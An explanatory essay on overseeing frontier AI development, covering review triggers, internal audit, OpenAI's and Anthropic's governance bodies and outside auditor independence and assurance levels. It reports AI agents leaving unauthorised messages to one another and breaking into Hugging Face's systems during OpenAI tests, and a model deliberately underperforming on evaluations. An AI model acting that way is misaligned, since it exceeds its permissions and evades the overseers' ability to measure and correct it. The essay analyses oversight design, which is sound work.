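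Oversight during development is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A check is worth its annual cost C if p × q × L is greater than C, where p is the chance in a given year of a serious harm before release, q is the chance that the check finds the problem and someone acts in time, and L is the loss the harm would cause. For a check that costs $10 million a year and works half the time, the expected harm, p × L, must exceed $20 million a year.

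Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If that were the whole loss, such a check would cost more than it saved even if an incident happened every year. The real loss was larger, since it included a two-week pause and whatever the incident cost Hugging Face. But the case for expensive checks rests mostly on rarer and much worse events, for which nobody has a reliable estimate of p.

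Early tests may also predict poorly. In 2025, Apollo reported that its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict the results of its tests for scheming itself. An evaluator who clears an early checkpoint on such evidence may do more harm than good by making others less careful. Apollo argues that early assessment need not delay a release, because assessors can work while training continues. That seems right unless the assessors find a problem, which would cause a delay.

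Monitoring, simple checkpoint tests, and a clear route for warnings therefore already look worth having. Full outside assessments of training runs are reasonable to try, perhaps alongside the current pilots with embedded evaluators, but their value is unproven.

### What should trigger a review

Software can monitor a model continuously, but people cannot carry out a thorough review every day, so something has to trigger each review. The main candidates are the computing power used, a measured capability, a date, an incident and a change of use.

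Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in a comparison of companies' safety practices, recorded that in late 2025 Anthropic ran full tests when a model's "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better training methods, had grown fourfold. If OpenAI had used such a rule, it would probably have missed the model behind the Hugging Face incident, which was about the same scale as one the company already had.

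Anthropic also tested after six months of fine-tuning, regardless of how much computing power was used. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and testing on a set date catches a series of small improvements that no one thought worth a review. But six months is too long to wait when problems develop quickly. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their first unauthorised message on 12 May and were inside Hugging Face's systems two months later.

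Measured capability is closer to what people are worried about. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had slowed one of its own models over such concerns. But a capability can trigger oversight only after someone measures it, and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, happened during the measurement. Models can also do badly on tests on purpose, and Apollo found evidence of this in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

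An incident is better evidence of danger than any forecast. METR wants companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents. But oversight that begins with an incident comes after the harm has happened, and it depends on someone recognising the incident. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May was an incident by any sensible definition, but it triggered no wider review.

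A review triggered by a change in how a model is used can happen before any harm occurs. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. This works when the new use has a clear start date, but much less well when use changes gradually. Claude took over its share of Anthropic's research bit by bit, so it would be hard to say when a review should have started.

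It makes sense to combine the triggers, since they fail in different cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, has suggested testing when a model surpasses the previous best during training, when a company gives it new tools, and when developments elsewhere make it more capable. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires light evaluations from the initial conception of a model onwards and a full risk assessment before it goes on the market. A light review whenever a company first let a new model run code with its usual protections off would also have suited the Hugging Face case, because it would have come before the break-in. Such reviews would be frequent, so they would have to be quick.

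### Red lines for automated research

The trigger for AI that does AI research may be the hardest to define. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of it, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, a review tied to release might never happen.

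The interviewers asked researchers about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems.

The first problem is how to specify a red line. A company can easily tell whether a model has reached a particular score on a coding test. But a model that passes may not speed up research much, and one that fails may speed it up a great deal. As one forecaster says, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. With a vaguer line, it is harder to tell whether a company has crossed it. The Beijing Consensus, an international statement that Field and colleagues cite, declares that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Claude already writes most of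 Anthropic's new code, under human direction. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as Claude improving itself, and whether a manager's general instruction counts as explicit approval.

Verification is difficult for a related reason. Programmers have used software to improve other software for decades, so an inspector would not find it unusual for a program to do so. One researcher at a frontier company called getting people to verify that they were following such rules "a nightmare". Others thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

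A threshold for starting oversight could block useful work if it is set too early and would not help if it is set too late. One researcher expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency: compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more information about internal deployment. Field and colleagues state that almost all participants favoured such measures, though only five clearly said they preferred them to rigid thresholds. The sample was small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts, and one person developed the categories for the answers. The study is better evidence of why red lines are hard to draw than of how many researchers oppose them. Compulsory reports would spare regulators from choosing a threshold years in advance,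 but regulators would still have to decide which reports called for action.

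## Supervision inside the company

The company's own staff are usually the first people able to carry out a review, whatever triggers it. How freely they can do so depends on who they report to. An engineer who thinks a training run should stop is in a difficult position if the only person they can tell is the manager who wants it finished.

Banks and other large companies deal with this problem by dividing responsibility for risk among managers, a risk function and internal audit, an arrangement auditors call the Three Lines Model. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested ways for AI companies to adopt it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for internal audit in particular.

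### Managers, risk staff and auditors

Managers own the risk, meaning the people who build a product are responsible for making it safe. Specialists in the risk function, for example in security or law, advise and challenge managers. Internal auditors, who do neither job, test whether managers and risk staff do what they claim and whether it works. They report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

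The risk function and internal audit both find fault with managers, but Schuett distinguishes them by what they tell the board. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how much the board can trust that assessment. If risk staff conclude from a test that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, auditors ask whether the test would have detected that ability.

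Managers therefore supervise, while internal auditors oversee, because they work outside the chain of command. The risk function is somewhere in between. Its staff do not run the work, but their head usually answers to the same chief executive as the managers do. For one training run, the three groups might divide the work like this:

| | Before the run | During the run | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
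| Managers | Choose the data, the rewards and the start date | Watch the run and decide whether to continue | Fix known problems and propose a release |
| Risk function | Sets limits and questions the plan | Receives alarms and challenges decisions to carry on | Gives its own estimate of the danger |
| Internal audit | Checks that someone outside the team approved the limits | Traces a sample of alarms to see who received them and what they did | Tells the board how far it can trust the test results |

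OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in show why a risk function and internal audit might matter. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. After the outage on 4 July, testing resumed within three days. A risk function with real authority could have contested both decisions. Internal auditors could have helped more at an earlier stage, by comparing the tests in progress with those that OpenAI's monitoring software covered and telling the board about the gap before any agent broke into a system.

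### The case for internal audit

Schuett's argument starts with the safety frameworks in which several companies have promised to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who would have to declare one have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. They may comply only with the letter of the framework. Auditors could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

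Auditors could also examine the company's tests. A company may never have tested for some dangerous capability, or its laboratory results may not reliably predict how the model behaves in use. The people who trained the model often run the tests too, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. Auditors with enough technical skill could run their own tests for deception.

The board would benefit from internal audit because most of its members work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett also thinks auditors could receive warnings from staff, while acknowledging that this is not typically their job. Suppose an engineer believes that a model is starting to seek power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for mentioning it. An auditor could take the concern to the board without any confidential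 information leaving the company. This would provide part of what *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks for, but not the route to regulators or an independent organisation.

Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks of internal audit. Auditors annoy busy people and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. Few people know both auditing and AI. Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. This seems the most serious problem, because a board can see a delay but may not be able to tell an auditor who has given in to managers from one who has found nothing wrong.

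### How a company could set it up

The most detailed plan comes from Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs a taskforce on AI governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers what auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should report and what they should have access to.

Auditors can examine the model itself to check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether safeguards such as refusals work. This kind of audit gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and goes out of date fastest. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as those that protect its weights, keep logs and raise alarms. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this.

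The cheapest audits examine governance, meaning who makes decisions and on what information. In September 2026, for example, Not For Private Gain compared two of OpenAI's documents. The Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, did not mention that a committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a release, a power OpenAI had since confirmed in writing. An internal auditor could have found the discrepancy in an afternoon. But a company can keep its documents in order and still have bad practices. Gomez and colleagues point out that Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed vulnerabilities it knew about.

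Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can work without sensitive information leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors recruited from the safety teams might also have to audit controls they had recently designed, though a cooling-off period would help. A company could also start by hiring an outside firm to do all the auditing, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before bringing most of the work in-house by 2024. This is quick, but it means sharing the most sensitive information with another company.

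High-risk areas in other industries are usually audited once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited annually would release about three models between audits. They recommend keeping the annual cycle for governance, auditing faster-moving areas more often and automating some checks. For sudden problems, they suggest a limited review within six to eight weeks. Even that would have been too slow at OpenAI in July, when the agents first accessed Hugging Face's servers six days after the outage.

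Access is the hardest part of internal auditing. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to see whatever they need, but a frontier company has good reason to limit who can reach its model weights. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control looks sensible, but they need interviews, incident records and often logs to check whether anyone uses it. At Boeing, auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow the documented procedures for the 737 MAX. Secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions would reduce the risk of giving auditors technical access. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state plainly that they can give only limited assurance.

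All this reasonably adapts what works elsewhere, but there is no evidence yet from a frontier AI company. Gomez and colleagues leave open which staffing arrangement would work best.

No frontier company is publicly known to have internal auditors who examine how it trains its models. Schuett found no internal audit function at any of them, but warned that some might have one under another name or might not have announced it. No newer company-by-company survey seems to exist. Anthropic has a team explicitly assigned to show how its alignment methods could fail, which resembles part of an auditor's job. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, probably have internal auditors for their finances, as listed companies normally do, but that is not evidence that anyone audits their training runs.

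The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change this. Its signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They do not have to give the job to internal auditors.

### Boards, trusts and safety committees

A company with an impressive board may still have no one checking the work. The board can give orders, but finding out what is happening is an auditor's job. Descriptions of a company's "governance" often mention the two together, which makes the difference easy to miss.

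OpenAI has the committee with the clearest powers. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. OpenAI confirmed the committee's powers in October 2025 in return for California's agreement not to oppose its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee must in effect approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. When the company's directors deal with safety, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, as Delaware News (2025) also reported.

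The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain called this encouraging, though nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed or why.

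It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The memorandum gives it oversight of development and deployment, but specifically mentions only halting releases. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The right of approval may well extend to such a model, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

The committee's chair may attend every company board meeting and is entitled to the information the board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about safety. If managers do not tell the company's directors that agents have been leaving one another messages, the chair may not hear of it either. The committee can ask for more, as Kolter's testimony shows, but its part-time members first have to know what to ask about. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the members have their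 own staff for this work, or that anyone told them about the warning signs in May.

The memorandum does not specify who can replace the committee's members. Presumably the foundation's board can, since it is that board's committee. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which led Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, to observe that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes her remark but also describes two directors who serve only on the foundation's board, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano joined that board and the committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

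Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model and recommends safeguards, so it is part of OpenAI's risk function, although its name resembles the committee's.

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council. Schuett described it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles for AI, and could not find a team at any frontier company that was responsible for risk as a whole. The description of the council fits a risk function better than a board. It leaves unclear whether the council can block a model, what information its members see and who can remove them.

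Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust of that name as an independent body of five trustees, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was empty in late October 2026. The trustees' main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public.

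Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, points out that the IPO filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, and the directors supervise the executives.

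Separately, the seven co-founders own a company that holds a single "Class F" share. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, so ordinary investors cannot outvote it however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

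Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although the founders helped select the original group. However, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain important actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares, neither of which covers an ordinary training run.

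Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. At first, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, with more to follow. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority in April 2026. One of them resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and according to loops, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

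It is also unclear whether a decision about a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for this in Anthropic's prospectus. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to hear about the problem, then persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would have to overrule the chief executive. The trust can therefore influence who runs Anthropic in the long term, but it has very little influence over what the company does from week to week.

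### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

An independent review found that the OpenAI board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of the company's AI, although people often describe the crisis as safety losing to profit. The crisis still shows the limits of formal power. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman. They could be defeated without losing that right because they needed employees to keep working and investors to keep funding the company, and they could not order either group to do so.

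Schuett cites reporting that the directors felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them, but advises caution because many details are not public. With an internal auditor's documented findings, the board could at least have shown employees why it had acted, and it might have found a less drastic remedy earlier. But people with jobs and money at stake might have opposed the dismissal regardless of the evidence, and Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether an auditor would have changed anything.

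Formal power was therefore not enough in 2023, and OpenAI's foundation could face the same problem today if it tried to remove Altman. The two delays Kolter described are weak evidence that things have changed, because employees and investors can tolerate a late model much more easily than the loss of a chief executive. Anthropic's employees have a formal role too, through a special class of share with a vote on certain limited matters, so a revolt against the trust might be possible within the rules.

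### Information, power and dependence

The chance that a check leads to action in time is f × a, where f is the chance that it finds the problem and a is the chance that someone with authority then acts on it. A board with power but little information has a low f, while an auditor with information but no power has a low a.

Suppose a board acts on 90% of the problems it hears about, but hears about only 20% of all problems. It would stop 18% of all problems. An auditor who finds 80% of problems but can only make recommendations to managers, who accept 20% of those recommendations, would stop 16%. If the auditor reported everything it found to the same board, they would stop 72%. The numbers are invented, and a real board would not believe everything it heard, but the example shows why giving more power to a badly informed board achieves so little.

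Companies have a good argument for relying on their own people. Insiders can follow a problem for months, see whether a repair lasted and talk to the person who made it. Insiders at OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble in May, when no outsider could have. Gomez and colleagues add that outside firms often don't know a company's systems and culture well enough to tell whether a control works in practice.

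The 27 June decision shows the limits of that argument. The staff who advised against stopping the tests had access to more information than any visitor would have, but they misjudged what it meant. There is no evidence that commercial pressure caused the mistake, and an outsider might have made it too. But employees depend on the company for their salaries, promotions and often shares, so even an honest judgement that work can continue is hard to take on trust.

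Insiders are therefore the best people to detect problems, but they should not make the final decision on whether the work is safe enough to continue. Reporting to the board reduces but does not eliminate an internal auditor's dependence on managers, since the company still pays the auditor. For this reason, Schuett regards outside auditors as an important complement. A company can improve its own arrangements without waiting for them. OpenAI, for example, could give Kolter's Safety and Security Committee a few full-time auditors, let them inspect training runs without asking the research teams' permission, and have the committee, not Altman, decide whether to keep them.

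## What makes an outside auditor independent and well informed

An outside auditor may still depend on the company for fees, future contracts and most of the evidence. The value of an audit therefore depends on the auditor's independence and access to information.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The auditor then assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. People also call narrower checks audits. Suppose a company claims that its model will not write working malware for customers. A capability test measures whether the model can write malware at all. Red-teamers try to trick the model into writing it. Peer reviewers read the company's account of its tests and judge whether the methods support the conclusion. A certifier formally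 states that the model or the company meets a published standard, often after an audit.

An auditor may draw on all this work but also has to establish whether the claim is true. For example, the auditor might confirm that the red team attacked the version customers use, and look for test results the company left out. Red-teaming alone cannot settle the matter, because someone with more skill or time might succeed where the red team failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes something more modest than an audit, in which outsiders confirm particular tests or claims about critical capabilities and safeguards "where appropriate".

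### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings.

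Letting a company shop around for auditors makes an inadequate safeguard more likely to pass, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors would mistakenly pass such a safeguard 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With one assigned auditor, the company has a 20% chance of passing. If it can try all five and publish only the best result, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to discourage shopping. A public list of every audit a company commissions, including those it abandons, would also help.

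They also insist that the fee must not depend on the result, but acknowledge that an auditor may still hope for repeat business. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to its independence. So few companies work at the frontier that an AI auditor would find it difficult to stay within that limit. With clients of equal size, it would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. The auditor could take on clients outside frontier AI, or the profession could accept a higher limit.

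Someone other than the company being audited could pay for the audit. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they would have to cover the losses, though some are trying to exclude AI from their policies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would make auditors less dependent on any one company, but an industry body would still have a lot of influence over whether they had enough money.

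Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require companies to pay into a fund for audits. A separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the auditors, and neither the auditors nor the companies would help run the fund. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which no company under review could veto. This has a precedent in medicine, where American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's reviews of their products since 1992. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, is funded through an independent trust that relies on Meta to keep adding money.

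The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and others in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. But it makes a compulsory fund look like the most promising option.

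### Scope, publication and personal ties

A company that sets the scope of an audit can get a favourable answer to an unimportant question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, decide what counts as success and widen the inquiry if they find something worrying. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to write a plan before testing begins and record any changes to it. These proposals are compatible as long as the report separates planned tests from those added later.

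Control of publication matters just as much. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The company could correct factual errors, but an arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI currently have more control than this over what outsiders publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that an assessment loses credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' notes and records.

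Some secrecy is in the public interest. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons.

Personal ties can disqualify an auditor too. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, excludes people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would apply this ban strictly to lead auditors and let others on the team disclose their shares instead, because so many experts own shares in frontier companies. They also recommend a cooling-off period for anyone moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. Auditors should not sell consulting to the companies they audit, and rotating auditors makes them less likely to grow too comfortable with those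 companies.

Employment ties an auditor especially strongly to the company being audited. Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. Evaluators and frontier company staff often belong to the same social circles and have similar ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be neutral but concede that nobody yet has a good way to measure ideological conflicts. Using auditors from several backgrounds is probably the best available precaution.

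### What each kind of access can check

An independent auditor with no inside information can do little more than any customer. Different kinds of access allow auditors to check different claims.

Access to the model lets auditors check how it behaves. With black-box access, they can send requests and read the answers, which is enough to test whether a model usually refuses to write malware. Gray-box access adds partial information about how the model reached an answer, such as its chain of thought, and may help reveal deliberate underperformance. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations. Auditors also need a helpful-only version if the claim is about the worst the model could do. They cannot learn what other models the company has by examining one model, however closely.

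Training records let auditors check claims about how a model came to behave as it does. For example, if a company says it never trained the model on the questions in a safety test, auditors could search the training data for those questions.

Records of compute allocation, meaning which chips did what work, help auditors check claims about the size and number of training runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days, they could perform about 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. If reliable logs account for 97% of that capacity, a hidden training run that month could have used at most about 3 × 10^24 operations. The auditors could rule out a secret run near the threshold, but not a small amount of secret retraining of an existing model.

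Auditors can use governance records, such as board minutes, approvals and incident reports, to check who approved a release and whether the company had completed the tests its own policy required. Interviews with staff help show whether people follow the policy when a deadline is close. An engineer may remember a warning that nobody wrote down, though staff may be afraid to speak or not know the answer.

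The most useful access is sometimes less risky to grant than other kinds. Gomez and colleagues point out that technical access carries the highest security risk, whereas much of the information about how a company organises its work is already public or nearly so. A company that refuses to share its model weights may therefore have no good reason to refuse interviews.

### Auditing the whole company

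*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A company may sell its best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally. It may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company can also protect its public product well but leave its model weights vulnerable to theft.

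For this reason, auditors should study the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. The paper sets out eight principles for doing this:

- cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI;
- judge the company as a whole;
- state how much confidence readers can have in the conclusions;
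- give auditors deep access, with strong security;
- keep findings current through monitoring and new reviews after major changes;
- use independent auditors with the right expertise;
- follow methods that another auditor could repeat;
- report the scope, conclusions and reasoning clearly.

Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, think a finding should apply only to a particular AI service in a particular setting, and that a focus on frontier developers neglects everyday harms to workers and customers. Limiting findings in this way is sensible for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system. It works less well for oversight of development, because a model can cause harm before it is part of any service. An auditor could judge the whole company and still specify which systems and dates the judgement covers.

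### The four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some chains of thought, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Limited testing found no evidence of a particular danger |
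| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access to important systems, samples of logs, compute records, decision records, interviews | Months or longer | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its rules in the cases examined |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
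| AAL-4, very high | AAL-3 access, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | Continuous | Very little, beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | The company complied, even if it was trying hard to cheat |

They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic in 2026 included interviews and figures on computing, as an AAL-2 audit would, but its subject was the pace of research.

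AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because auditors would need to know that they had seen everything important. Someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick, so monitoring has to be continuous and very thorough. But the records that would expose cheating also contain the company's most valuable secrets.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might help, because it lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. However, current versions need too much computing power for frontier models. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a related method that uses sealed areas of chips to keep both the model and the evaluator's tests private. They have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

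Besides the technical obstacles, AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors and funding from someone other than the company. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues found that nobody had yet established the criteria or institutions to accredit AI evaluators. In January, Brundage and colleagues had thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if major investment began soon, but those dates now look optimistic.

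### One claim at each level

If a company says it tests every model before anyone there uses it, the auditor and the company first have to agree on which tests count and what "use" means.

In an AAL-1 audit, the company would give the auditor the test dates and the date of first use for one model, and a signed statement about the others. The auditor could conclude that nothing in the documents for that model contradicted the claim. Readers would have to rely on the company's statement for every other model.

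An AAL-2 auditor could compare test logs with computing records for a sample of models and ask engineers when they began using each model. Suppose the company has 200 internal models, staff used five of them too early, and the auditor checks 20 at random. There is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of the five. Interviews would improve the odds of finding early use, but the auditor could vouch only for the cases examined.

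With AAL-3 access, the auditor would see every known model come into use and could check for unexplained computing, so the auditor's conclusion could cover all the monitored systems. That conclusion might still be wrong if the company had tampered with the monitoring or had hidden a small model in computing power unaccounted for in the logs.

At AAL-4, the chips would produce signed records of their work, separate teams would make surprise visits, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden machines. An auditor could then endorse the claim without assuming the company was honest.

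A company's claim that it kept its own promises might not be very reassuring, even if it is true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule requiring tests before use would not have prevented the break-in. Auditors therefore need to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own promises.

### Standards for evaluators and companies

The AEF-1 standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, the research organisation RAND and six other groups founded in December 2025. The standard requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time for a proper evaluation, and that they are free to choose their methods and present their results. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on access or publication. At minimum, they must be able to send the model open-ended queries, so an evaluation could meet the standard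 without examining how the company trained the model or who approved it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap in AEF-1, which assumes the evaluator already has adequate access and doesn't address who can get and keep it. Among the 12 African evaluation projects the paper covers, groups that designed tests but did not control the necessary computing power, funding or model access were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI institute wrote tests on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running the models. An auditor whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a similar problem, even if its tests are well designed.

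The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers evaluators further guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. This may make their methods more consistent, but best-practice guidance does not oblige companies to give evaluators access.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that make up an organisation's system for managing the AI it develops or uses. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify these management systems. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how dangerous a model must be before a company has to stop training it, and the company defines which of its activities the management system covers. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence of an orderly process but weak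 evidence that a particular model is safe.

### Inspecting the auditors

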